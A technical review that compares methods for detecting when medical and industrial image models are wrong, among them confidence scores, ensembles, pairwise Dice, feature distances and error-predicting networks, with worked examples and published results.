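For blur, low resolution and moderate darkness, the 95% confidence intervals of the two scores don't overlap, so the advantage of internal confidence is probably real. Ferdous's figures for clean photographs, 0.49 for stated and 0.92 for internal confidence, are much weaker evidence because they are based on a single error. SmolVLM stated a usable confidence number in only one of 15 attempts. Its internal confidence, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.96, was less reliable than Qwen2-VL's.

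Both confidence scores failed in severe darkness. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while its internal confidence fell by only 0.057. Temperature scaling fitted on clean photographs raised the expected calibration error (ECE) in the dark from 0.650 to 0.756. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model, since a confidence threshold applied afterwards would not catch the problem.

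Internal confidence is a better first choice than stated confidence where it is available. However, results from food photographs may not apply to medical scans, and internal confidence was only slightly better than chance for two of the models that missed every pneumothorax in Kale and Bajwa's test. Some companies don't release token probabilities, so users of commercial models may have to rely on stated confidence.

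Training can make stated confidence more informative. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward a model when its stated confidence matches an outside measure of the report's correctness. The model can rate whole reports or single sentences, so a radiologist can go straight to the doubtful ones. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) trained MedGemma to state its confidence and tested it on three sets of medical questions. Its confidence was high on the set where it got 81% right, moderate where it got 46% and low where it got 23%. On the first two sets, wrong answers tended to have lower confidence than right ones, but on the hardest set the two groups overlapped, so stated confidence could not identify which answers were wrong.

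Larger models also vary in how well their confidence matches their correctness. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) had models list possible diagnoses with a probability for each, and several gave substantial probability to clinically unacceptable diagnoses. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best match between confidence and correctness, while several open and medical models had negative scores.

### A confidence score from internal measurements

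A model's output probabilities are only part of its internal calculations. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology model from the company Harrison.ai that derives a confidence score from three of these calculations, all from the last token of the answer. Two concern attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier piece of the image or text contributes to that token. The model calculates these weights many times in parallel, in units called attention heads.

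1. Attention entropy measures how widely the weights are spread. Widely spread attention counts as uncertainty.
2. Disagreement between heads measures how much the weights differ from one head to another.
3. Instability measures how much the size of the token's internal representation varies from layer to layer.

The software adds up the three measurements with fixed weights, subtracts the total from 1 and displays the result as high, medium or low confidence.

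The attention measurements need a correction because models of this type often give a large share of attention to a few tokens that carry little meaning, called attention sinks. Suppose one such token receives 91% of the attention and three parts of the image receive 3% each. The attention looks sharply focused, so the entropy is low and the confidence score is high. Without the sink, the remaining attention is spread evenly over the three parts, so the entropy is as high as possible. The software therefore removes the sinks, recalculates the score and shows both versions.

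In the published examples, the correction was small. For a chest X-ray with a 3.5-centimetre mass, confidence dropped from 0.81 to 0.79. Confidence stayed between 0.80 and 0.82 for four questions about a broken ankle and fell to 0.76 for an off-topic question about Wilhelm Röntgen's historic X-ray of a hand.

Mall and colleagues interpret the lower score for the historic X-ray as a sign that the method recognises unfamiliar images. But the model answered that question correctly, so a threshold of 0.78 would have deferred a right answer. The report gives no failure AUROC or other measure of how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, and a handful of examples scoring between 0.76 and 0.82 is too few to tell. The researchers describe the method as early and uncalibrated.

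They also showed the model an artificial chest X-ray containing an apple. It identified the apple as a breast prosthesis and stuck to that answer with high confidence when challenged. The company's own system uses a separate check to reject unfamiliar images before the model reports on them.

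## Does disagreement between models reveal errors?

A single network's confidence score shares that network's weaknesses. A network that has learned to treat faint lines as harmless will pass a hairline crack with high confidence, but a second network may have learned something else. When two networks give different answers for the same weld, at least one of them is wrong, and the system can defer the weld without knowing which. The comparison gives no warning if both networks make the same mistake.

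### How to get several opinions

A deep ensemble is a group of networks that developers train for the same task. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in machine learning, describes the usual recipe:

1. Make several copies of a network and give each one different random starting weights.
2. Train every copy on the same images, in a different random order.
3. Run each new image through all the copies and average their class probabilities.

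Many sets of weights fit the training images about equally well, so separately trained copies of a network end up different. They tend to agree on images like those in training and to disagree on unusual ones, where training has not pushed them towards the same answer. An ensemble of ten networks needs about ten times as much computation as one, both to train and to run.

Monte Carlo dropout produces several answers from one network. Developers normally use dropout only during training, to stop the network from relying too much on any one part. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on afterwards, so a different random part of the network produces the answer each time the same image passes through. The software might make ten passes and average the results. The score that performed best overall in the tests by Bungert and colleagues was an average of this kind.

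Test-time augmentation alters the image instead. The software mirrors it, rotates it slightly or changes the brightness, runs each version through the same network, and compares the results. If the network draws outlines, the software has to undo the mirroring or rotation before comparing them. Kalita and Singh's test of unstable predictions used the same idea and did slightly worse than softmax confidence.

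Dropout passes and predictions on altered images all use the same learned weights. A network that misses faint lines will probably miss them in a mirrored image too. The networks in an ensemble are trained separately, so they have at least some chance of making different mistakes.

### Undecided models and divided models

An averaged probability of 50% can mean two things. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating ensembles, describes the extremes: either every network is undecided, or half are sure of one answer and half are sure of another. A standard formula separates the two:

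H(average prediction) = average of the networks' own H + mutual information

H is entropy, and the left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is high when the individual networks give uncertain predictions, as they should for an ambiguous image. The mutual information is the remainder, and it is high when the networks disagree. Researchers often call the expected entropy aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information epistemic uncertainty.

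Suppose four networks estimate the probability that a weld is cracked:

| Weld | Probability of a crack from each network | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Disputed | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

For the disputed weld, the average prediction is 0.50, which has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693. Each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.056, so the remaining 0.637 comes from disagreement between the networks.

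In theory, the factory can use the split to decide what to do next. The ambiguous weld needs a sharper radiograph or another kind of test, while the disputed one suggests that the developers should add similar welds to the training images. The split matters less for deferral, because both welds have an average confidence of 0.50 and go to an inspector anyway. Neither part helps if the "clear" weld is actually cracked, because all four networks are then confidently wrong and their numbers are the same as those for a sound weld.

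Experiments cast doubt on whether the split works even for diagnosis. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. For all twelve methods that allow the split, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, the two parts ranked the images in similar orders, with rank correlations from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. Some correlation is natural because ambiguous images were also rarer in the training data, but they estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

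Most methods came within 0.014 of a single ordinary network's failure AUROC, which measures how well a method separates right predictions from wrong ones. For classifying familiar images, an ensemble may therefore improve error detection only slightly for the extra computation it requires.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) compared 19 combinations of methods on lung nodules, throat tumours and photographs of the retina. In every combination that modelled disagreement separately, the disagreement part was on average less than a fifth as large as the ambiguity part, so adding the two gave little more information than the ambiguity part alone. Multiplying the disagreement by a constant did not help. The imbalance was worse for dropout than for ensembles, which performed best overall. They suggest that this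 is because separate training runs produce different networks, while dropout can only vary a single one.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) points out that the formula for mutual information does not refer to learning or additional data, although engineers often read a high value as a sign that more training data would help. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* advises developers to check whether the split is useful in practice for each application.

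Disagreement can still be a useful warning when its cause is unclear. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) describes three networks that outlined brain tumours on 271 artificially degraded scans. Their disagreement rose by about 31% under severe blur and about 23% under severely uneven brightness, while the confidence of a single network barely changed. A hospital could monitor disagreement to notice when a scanner starts producing worse images.

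### Five monitors for a closed commercial product

Hospitals can't build an ensemble out of a commercial product whose weights and probabilities are secret. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative that needs only the product's final answer. The Stanford team monitored an FDA-cleared program that checks head CT scans for intracranial haemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull. The program outputs a yes or no and marks suspicious slices of the scan.

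The researchers trained five networks of different designs on 18,370 public CT studies. Each network gives its own yes or no, and the software counts how many agree with the product. Radiologists helped to turn that count into advice:

| Monitors that agree | Product reports bleeding | Product reports no bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Increased confidence | Increased confidence |
| 3 or 4 | Similar confidence | Similar confidence |
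| 1 or 2 | Decreased confidence | Similar confidence |
| 0 | Decreased confidence | Decreased confidence |

Carey reports in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* that the radiologist sees the result as green, yellow or red. If it is red, they should set the product's answer aside and read the scan as usual.

The test used 2,919 CT studies from Stanford, 1,315 of them with bleeding. The product was wrong in 592.

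| | All five monitors agreed with the product | At least one disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product right | 1,479 | 848 | 2,327 |
| Missed bleeds | 117 | 415 | 532 |
| False alarms | 21 | 39 | 60 |
| All cases | 1,617 | 1,302 | 2,919 |

The paper divides its counts into "positive" and "negative" cases. The counts match the true number of bleeds only if these words refer to the product's answer, and the table uses that meaning.

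The product was wrong in 35% of the studies where at least one monitor disagreed and in 8.5% of those where all five agreed. A hospital that accepted only unanimous results would accept 55% of all results, and the error rate among accepted results would fall from 20% to 8.5%.

But in 138 of the 592 errors, or about 23%, all five monitors agreed with the product, so the radiologist would have seen a green signal. Most of these errors were missed bleeds. Fang and colleagues warn that such cases could give doctors false confidence and raise the risk of misdiagnosis.

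The researchers found that most of these scans showed extremely faint haemorrhages or features that closely resembled bleeding. Calcium deposits and tumours, for example, can look dense on CT, as blood does. In a smaller set of 281 scans with detailed annotations, blood volume was by far the best predictor of full agreement on patients with bleeding. The monitors were therefore most useful for confirming large bleeds, which are also the easiest for a radiologist to see.

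The signal caught fewer errors than the disagreement itself did, because it turned red for a missed bleed only when all five monitors found the bleed. The accuracy gains that Fang and colleagues report imply that red signals flagged about 100 of the 532 bleeds the product missed, or roughly one in five. A looser rule would catch more errors but would also send more correct results for review.

### How prevalence changes the benefit

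Bleeding was far more common in the test set than in most hospital departments, so the researchers resampled the scans to prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5%. They assumed that a radiologist corrects every error that gets a red signal. The table shows approximate counts per 1,000 scans, calculated from their reported rates.

| Prevalence | Missed bleeds found | Needless reviews of "no bleeding" results | False alarms corrected | Needless reviews of "bleeding" results |
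|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23 | 11 | 8 | 8.9 |
| 15% | 11 | 13 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 4 | 14 | 11 | 1.4 |

When bleeding is rare, the product can miss only a few bleeds but can wrongly flag many healthy patients. At 5% prevalence, more than half of its "bleeding" results would be wrong, so checking them is valuable. Red signals raised the accuracy of those results by 38% in relative terms at 5% prevalence, compared with 4.7% at 30% prevalence.

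For "no bleeding" results, Fang and colleagues conclude that the gain outweighs the needless reviews only at 30% prevalence. They reach this conclusion by comparing the percentages directly, which treats a needless review as if it were as bad as a missed bleed. At 5% prevalence, a hospital would make fewer than four needless reviews for each missed bleed it found. By Chow's rule, the warnings are worthwhile if a missed bleed is worse than about five reviews, which it surely is. However, the rule doesn't account for loss of trust. Stanford HAI warns that unnecessary alerts can undermine trust, and red signals don't help a doctor who has started ignoring them.

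The monitors got better at detecting errors as the team added networks, up to four or five, and their performance levelled off after roughly 10,000 training studies. Stanford HAI reports that performance also differed by patients' gender, age and race, so an average result may not hold for every group.

### When the answer is an outline

Many medical programs segment a scan rather than classify it, which means they draw the outline of an organ or tumour. The program labels every pixel, or every voxel (the three-dimensional counterpart), as inside or outside. Doctors use the outline to measure growth or plan surgery and radiotherapy.

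An outline is rarely just right or wrong, so researchers grade it with the Dice score, which compares two outlines A and B:

Dice = 2 × (voxels in both A and B) / (voxels in A + voxels in B)

The Dice score is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that do not overlap. To grade a program, researchers compare its outline with an expert's. To detect failures in use, when no expert outline exists, the software can compare the outlines of several networks two at a time and average the scores. This average, called the pairwise Dice, covers ten pairs when there are five networks.

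Suppose three networks outline a liver tumour. Networks A and B each mark 100 voxels and have 90 in common, so their Dice score is 180 / 200, or 0.90. Network C marks only 60 voxels and shares 48 with A and 44 with B, so it scores 96 / 160 = 0.60 with A and 88 / 160 = 0.55 with B. The pairwise Dice is the average of the three scores, 0.68, which would probably be low enough to send the scan to a radiologist.

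A simpler method averages confidence over all the voxels in the scan, but this can hide a serious error in a small structure. Take two scans of one million voxels each. In one, the network fails on a small tumour and gives 1,000 voxels a confidence of 0.60. In the other, it outlines a large liver correctly but gives 20,000 voxels along the border a confidence of 0.70. All other voxels score 0.999. The average is 0.9986 for the tumour scan and 0.9930 for the liver scan, so the system would defer the liver scan instead of the tumour scan.

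*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) compared such methods on scans of brain tumours, hearts, prostates, kidney tumours and lungs with COVID-19. Most of the test sets included a realistic shift, such as a new hospital, another brand of scanner or a different mix of tumours. The pairwise Dice of a five-network ensemble was the best method overall, and the pairwise Dice of several dropout passes was a close second. Average voxel confidence was usually among the worst.

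On the kidney and COVID-19 scans, using the ensemble's pairwise Dice instead of a single network's average confidence lowered the AURC by more than 0.1. This means the accepted outlines had a Dice score more than 0.1 higher, averaged over all coverages. Some of this gain came from the ensemble's better outlines rather than from better detection of bad ones.

Pairwise Dice did not detect a failure on a kidney scan in which the ensemble had outlined an extra kidney and masses outside the kidneys. The score was high because the networks agreed on the wrong regions.

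Running several networks takes a lot of computation, so researchers are looking for checks that need less. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) describes a check for brain tumour segmentation that simulates a change in scanning conditions and measures how much a single network's outline changes. It matched the AUROC of a three-network ensemble. Training the network to ignore such changes did not improve its outlines and made the check worse at detecting failures.

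### A test on a liver program in clinical use

*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) tested six scores for detecting failures in a program already in use at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. The program averages the outlines of five networks, so comparing those outlines takes almost no extra computation. The test covered 500 patients, 400 from the centre's own database and 100 from outside sites in seven countries. Three readers rated each outline, and an outline counted as a failure if at least two thought it needed major editing. There were 18 failures, many in livers with an unusual shape or extensive disease.

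The researchers set the threshold for each score on 400 other patients. The counts below follow from their reported rates.

| Score | Failures caught, of 18 | False alarms, of 482 good outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise surface Dice | 18 | about 70 |
| Pairwise Dice | 16 | about 110 |
| Ensemble uncertainty, voxel by voxel | 15 | about 190 |
| Softmax confidence | 9 | about 120 |
| Energy | 4 | about 100 |
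| Softmax with temperature scaling | 3 | about 30 |

Pairwise surface Dice, a new variant of pairwise Dice, measures how much of the outlines' surfaces lie within 2 millimetres of each other. A liver is large, so a badly placed edge hardly changes the overall overlap, and the threshold for ordinary pairwise Dice had to be about 0.993. At that level, a small random difference can look like a failure. The surface version is more sensitive to errors at the edge, which are the errors a doctor has to correct.

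Catching all 18 failures doesn't prove that the method catches every failure. A method that catches only 85% of failures would have about a 5% chance of catching all 18. The paper gives a confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00 for both groups of patients, but this comes from resampling the same failures, and because the method caught all of them, every resample gives 100%. The advantage over ordinary pairwise Dice rests on two failures and could easily be due to chance. The advantage over softmax confidence, which missed half of the failures and raised more false alarms, is much more convincing.

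The perfect result applies only to the 18 outlines that the majority vote counted as failures, which were probably the more obvious ones. The most experienced radiologist judged about 10% of the centre's own outlines and 12% of the outside ones to be failures, or roughly 52 in total.

### Small tumours and missing outlines

Comparing networks' outlines cannot reveal a structure that every network misses, because there are no outlines to compare. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) tested five-network ensembles on a wide range of body structures in CT and MRI scans from outside sources. Disagreement detected bad outlines with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, and reviewing the most uncertain 20% of structures caught 75% of the failures for one network design and 81% for the other. But disagreement could not reveal any of the structures that were missed entirely, which numbered 75 for the first design and 88 for the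 second.

Even when deferral works, it may leave the difficult cases to people. In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026) trained networks on 103 patients with liver cancer and tested them on patients from other hospitals. Their confidence score was the average tumour probability inside the predicted outline, or zero if the network found no tumour. The best network completely missed the tumours in 28.8% of 118 outside scans, each of which had at least one tumour. Deferring the 35 scans with the lowest confidence reduced this to 7.2% of the accepted scans and raised the average Dice score from 0.37 to 0.52.

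Most of the deferred scans showed small tumours. Their median tumour volume was 1.9 millilitres, about the size of a ball 1.5 centimetres across, compared with 27 millilitres for the accepted scans. In 22 of the 35 deferred scans, the network had found no tumour. A radiologist would therefore still have to outline most of the small tumours by hand. Deferring every empty result would also work less well in a general clinic, where most scans have no tumour and an empty result is usually correct.

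An accepted scan can also contain tumours that the network missed. The typical patient in this group had five tumours, and the network found only 3% of those smaller than 1 millilitre, compared with 81% of those larger than 20 millilitres. A high-confidence outline around the largest tumour can give the whole scan a high score even when the network misses several small ones.

### Why models fail together

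Averaging or comparing networks works best when their errors are independent. If each of the five Stanford monitors had independently missed half of the 532 bleeds that the product missed, all five would have missed about 3% of them, or 17. In fact, all five missed 117, or 22%, because a bleed too faint for one network tends to be too faint for the others.

Similar training data makes models' errors overlap more. Kutlu and colleagues trained three very different network designs on the same patients, then ranked the outside scans by how well each network outlined the tumours. Two copies of the same convolutional design, trained on different subsets of the patients, produced rankings with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was still 0.86 between the convolutional network and a state-space network, a newer type that processes images differently, so changing the design added very little disagreement.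 Averaging the two designs gave a Dice score of 0.364, slightly below the 0.366 of the better one alone.

A likely explanation is that the training data contained too few small tumours for any of the designs to learn to recognise them. The median tumour volume in the training scans was 108.5 millilitres, about seven times the median in the outside scans. Only 1.9% of the training patients had less than 5 millilitres of tumour, compared with 31.4% of the 118 outside patients.

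A third design, a transformer, failed on a partly different set of scans, but it was also the least accurate. In one patient it missed a 127-millilitre tumour and outlined the spleen instead, with a maximum probability of 0.999. When a second model often disagrees because it is often wrong, most of the disagreements are false alarms.

A second model with a different design can still help if it is good enough. Gupta and Singla (2026), in *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*, trained one network to outline polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared its outlines with those of several additional models on 1,223 images from other sources.

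| Second model | AUROC for detecting failed outlines |
|---|---|
| Same design, trained separately | 0.923 |
| SegFormer-B0, a transformer trained separately | 0.960 |
| MedSAM, guided by the first model's outline | 0.863 |

MedSAM had the most unusual design but gave the weakest warning of errors. It needs a box around the object to outline, and the researchers took that box from the first network's answer. If the first network marks a fold of healthy bowel, MedSAM outlines the same fold and appears to confirm the mistake. To catch such a mistake, a second model has to examine the whole image without input from the first.

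Easy cases, in which one of the models marked nothing, partly inflate these AUROCs. Without those cases, the AUROC fell to 0.876 for the transformer and 0.783 for the network of the same design. The two figures come from slightly different sets of images, but the transformer's advantage did not depend on the easy cases.

Training a second model on different data should make it even more independent. The Stanford monitors may have lacked this advantage, because Fang and colleagues do not know whether the commercial product was trained on the same public scans. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues, 2026) combined existing programs that differ in both method and data. The programs outline the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. Two are neural networks, and three match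 each scan to atlases, which are brain scans that experts have already outlined. Some were built from scans of patients with dementia and others from scans of patients with epilepsy.

Disagreement among three of these programs flagged grossly wrong outlines in all three groups of patients, and the three were as accurate as all five together. This kind of independence can also cause false alarms, because experts define the edges of the hippocampus in several ways. Programs that follow different definitions can disagree about a good outline, which a person then has to check.

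Models can also share errors because they were trained on the same labels. Two networks trained on the Pratt & Whitney inspection records would learn the same mistakes from those records, however different their designs. To make the second network more independent, the company would need labels from another source. For example, it could cut open some of the fan blades that inspectors had passed and look for cracks.

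## Do internal features and explanation maps reveal hidden errors?

Most deferral systems ignore a network's internal features, which are available without the expense of training a second network on different data. These features describe an image in far more detail than a confidence score does, so an image that the network gets wrong with high confidence may still have unusual features. Researchers have tried measuring how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, training a separate model to predict errors, and checking heat maps of the image areas that influenced the answer.

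### What a confidence score leaves out

A weld classifier built on ViT-B/16 reduces 768 features to four logits and then to a single softmax confidence. Very different images can get the same confidence.

Suppose a simpler classifier uses only two features, a and b, and its logit for "sound" exceeds its logit for "cracked" by 2a − b. A sound weld has a = 3 and b = 2, so the gap is 4 and the confidence is 0.98. A cracked weld in a badly exposed radiograph has a = 7 and b = 10, which also gives a gap of 4, so the classifier classifies it as sound with the same confidence. If b never exceeded 4 in the training images, a value of 10 is a warning sign, but the softmax confidence does not reflect it.

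Shin and Kim point out that, for any given image, softmax confidence responds to small changes along only one direction in ViT-B/16's 768-dimensional feature space. Small changes along the other 767 directions barely affect it. The same is true of almost any single number calculated from 768 features, so the argument doesn't prove that the ignored directions contain useful warnings, which only experiments can establish.

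### Measuring distance in feature space

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image lies from the average of a class, in standard deviations. Suppose sound welds have an average brightness of 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and an average edge strength of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A weld with a brightness of 14 and an edge strength of 5 is two standard deviations from the average. A weld with a brightness of 10 and an edge strength of 7 is four standard deviations away, so it is more unusual, although its values differ less from the average. The general formula also accounts for features that vary together:

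d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the image's list of features, μ is the class average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

This distance works best when each class forms a single oval cloud around its average. Nearest-neighbour methods don't assume this shape. They measure the distance from the new image to its closest training images, or to the tenth or hundredth closest, so that one odd training image has little influence.

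Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed a score, now known as TrustScore, in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*. Unlike the previous two methods, it always takes the classifier's prediction into account. The software discards outliers from each class of training images, then divides the distance from the new image to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class. If a model classifies a weld as sound, but the nearest sound weld is 6 units away and the nearest cracked one is 3, the score is 3 / 6 = 0.5. A score below 1 means that another class is closer than the predicted one.

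Jiang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a classifier with a high TrustScore probably agrees with the best possible classifier. The answer can still be wrong, because even the best classifier would pass a cracked weld that looks exactly like a sound one. In their experiments, TrustScore beat the classifier's own confidence when the number of features was small or moderate, but it had more difficulty when the number was large.

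Other methods combine feature measurements with softmax confidence. SIRC, for example, uses either the overall size of the features or the size of the part outside their main directions of variation.

### Why unfamiliarity is a poor guide to errors

Shin and Kim compared these methods on ImageNet classifiers under 77 kinds of shift. Seventy-five were artificial damage, such as blur and noise, at various strengths. The other two were a set of photographs that are difficult for networks to classify and a set of artistic renditions of familiar objects. The table gives the average failure AUROC for three of the five main networks.

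| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| TrustScore | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| SIRC, with the part outside the main directions | 0.847 | 0.853 | 0.832 |

None of the feature-based scores clearly beat softmax confidence. On ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis distance was worse than chance at detecting errors, because the features of misclassified images tended to be closer to the training data than those of correctly classified images. TrustScore did much better, probably because it checks the image against the predicted class.

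Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours are popular methods for out-of-distribution detection, which overlaps only partly with error detection. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibration, cites an observation by SIRC's developers that many methods which beat softmax at detecting unfamiliar images are worse at separating right from wrong predictions on familiar ones.

Distances also mix useful features with irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues argue that only a few feature dimensions help identify any given kind of unfamiliar image, and that developers can't know which ones without examples of that kind. A distance over all 768 features may therefore reflect harmless variation in exposure more than the faint line that matters.

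Results on everyday photographs may also be too optimistic for factories and hospitals. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that standard detectors of unfamiliar images perform worse when all the training images come from one narrow field, such as medical imaging or industrial inspection. In the benchmarks of *CORE* (2026), performance also differed between convolutional networks and transformers, most of all for feature-based methods.

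### CANARY

In October 2026, Shin and Kim introduced CANARY, which looks for information in the features that softmax confidence lacks. It needs no further training of the classifier and works in four steps:

1. Take the training images that the classifier gets right and find the 512 directions along which their features vary most. Remove those directions from every image's features. For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 numbers per image, called the residual.
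2. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th closest residual among the correct training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert this distance to a percentile, the share of correctly classified validation images that lie farther away. Convert softmax confidence to a percentile in the same way, as the share of those images with lower confidence.
4. Combine the two percentiles, using a weight w chosen on ordinary validation images:

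S = w × ln(softmax percentile) + (1 − w) × ln(distance percentile)

If w is 0.8, an image with a softmax percentile of 0.60 and a distance percentile of 0.02 has a combined score of −1.19. The distance percentile means that 98% of correct images lie closer to their class. A second image, with a softmax percentile of 0.40 and a distance percentile of 0.50, scores −0.87. Softmax confidence alone would rank the first image as safer, but CANARY defers it before the second because its combined score is lower.

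The method removes the main directions because they mostly separate the classes, which softmax confidence already reflects. Shin and Kim found evidence of this overlap. When they tested the distance by itself, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all training images raised the failure AUROC by 5.6 percentage points, but the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points once they added softmax confidence. The removal step had little effect on the final score, since the failure AUROC changed by at most 0.0021 whether they removed no directions or 90% of them. Comparing with the predicted class was still worthwhile because comparing with all classes made the results on difficult photographs less reliable.

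Across five networks and 77 kinds of shift, there were 385 test conditions. CANARY matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of them by excess AURC and in 379 by failure AUROC. Its largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002, while SIRC lost up to 0.039 and TrustScore up to 0.133. The average gains were small, however:

| Network | Failure AUROC, softmax | Failure AUROC, CANARY | Undetected errors per 1,000, softmax | Undetected errors per 1,000, CANARY |
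|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 155.3 | 153.3 |

The last two columns show the AUGRC, the number of undetected errors averaged over all coverages. Even on EfficientNet-B4, the network with the weakest softmax scores, CANARY prevented only about two undetected errors per 1,000 images. CANARY helped more on artistic renditions, where the failure AUROC of another network, Swin-B, rose from 0.820 to 0.839.

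The gain was generally larger where softmax confidence was weaker. Shin and Kim checked this with two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. The version with the weaker softmax scores gained 0.42 percentage points and the other gained 0.08. A developer can therefore use ordinary validation images to estimate whether CANARY is likely to be worthwhile. It adds about 50 microseconds per image, which is little extra time even for a small gain.

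CANARY can't detect an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class. For example, the malignant lesions that Bungert and colleagues found deep among the benign ones could have both high softmax confidence and a short distance to the predicted class.

Shin and Kim didn't test CANARY on medical or industrial images, and they list medical imaging as future work. Their settings might not suit a factory. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, but a factory may have only a few dozen images of a rare defect, so there would be no 100th closest example of that defect.

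Some evidence suggests that similar combinations work on medical scans. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* checks brain tumour segmentations by simulating new scanning conditions, replacing the feature statistics that reflect a scan's style with those of training scans. This check and the entropy of the network's output caught different failures. Averaging their ranks gave the strongest and most consistent detection from a single network.

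### Models trained to recognise errors

Developers can train a second model to predict when the first one is wrong, instead of choosing a distance formula. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) introduced ConfidNet, an early and influential example.

ConfidNet is trained to estimate the probability that the classifier assigned to the true class. If a classifier gives a cracked weld a probability of 0.95 for "no anomaly" and 0.05 for "cracking", its softmax confidence is 0.95, but the true-class probability is 0.05. When the true-class probability is above 0.5, the prediction is right, because no other class can have a higher probability. With four classes, a true-class probability below 0.25 means that the prediction is wrong.

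In use, the true class is unknown, so a small network has to estimate the true-class probability from the classifier's features. Corbière and colleagues first trained the classifier and froze it, then trained the small network on the same labelled images to match this probability. Finally, they adjusted a separate copy of the classifier's feature layers for this task, which left the original predictions unchanged.

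ConfidNet beat softmax confidence on every dataset tested, but only slightly. The failure AUROC rose from 0.915 to 0.921 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.857 to 0.863 on CIFAR-100. TrustScore did worse than softmax on both. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* later benchmarked advanced scores on medical images and found that none had a consistent advantage.

An error predictor has few errors to learn from, because a good classifier gets nearly all its training images right. Corbière and colleagues tried training their error predictor, ConfidNet, on the 10% of images they had held back from the classifier. Average precision for finding errors fell from 57% to 33% for one handwritten-digit classifier, because the small set contained too few errors. Average precision rose only on CIFAR-100, by 0.17 percentage points. The held-back set there contained plenty of errors, because the classifier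 was right on only 66% of those images, compared with 96% of its training images.

Estimating the true-class probability somewhat eases the shortage of errors to learn from, because even correct predictions show how close the classifier came to a mistake. The shortage can be worse in a factory, where a classifier that is 99% accurate on 5,000 held-out images would make only 50 errors, of which perhaps a handful would be missed defects.

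#### Correcting predictions automatically

*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) used predicted errors to change the answer instead of deferring it. Its classifier sorted skin photographs into seven types of lesion, four benign and three malignant. A second model used the seven class probabilities to predict whether the answer was wrong. If it predicted an error, a third model predicted whether the classifier had confused benign with malignant. If so, the system switched to the most probable type in the opposite group.

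On 1,512 test images, the number of confusions between benign and malignant fell from 220 to 145. The breakdown is less encouraging:

| Error | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Benign lesion called malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Malignant lesion called benign | 67 | 70 |
| Wrong type within the correct group | 94 | 105 |

The improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms, while missed malignant lesions rose by three. The paper's claim of a 34% reduction in dangerous errors is therefore misleading for cancer screening. On prostate tissue, by contrast, missed cancers fell from 136 to 115 and false alarms from 55 to 52.

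The reported precision and F1 scores imply that the error predictor caught only about 39% of errors on the skin images and 10% on the prostate images. It used the classifier's probabilities, not its features, so it lacked any information the probabilities leave out. On the skin images, about two thirds of the classifications it flagged were wrong, so its flags could still help choose cases to send to a dermatologist.

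#### Finding objects that a detector missed

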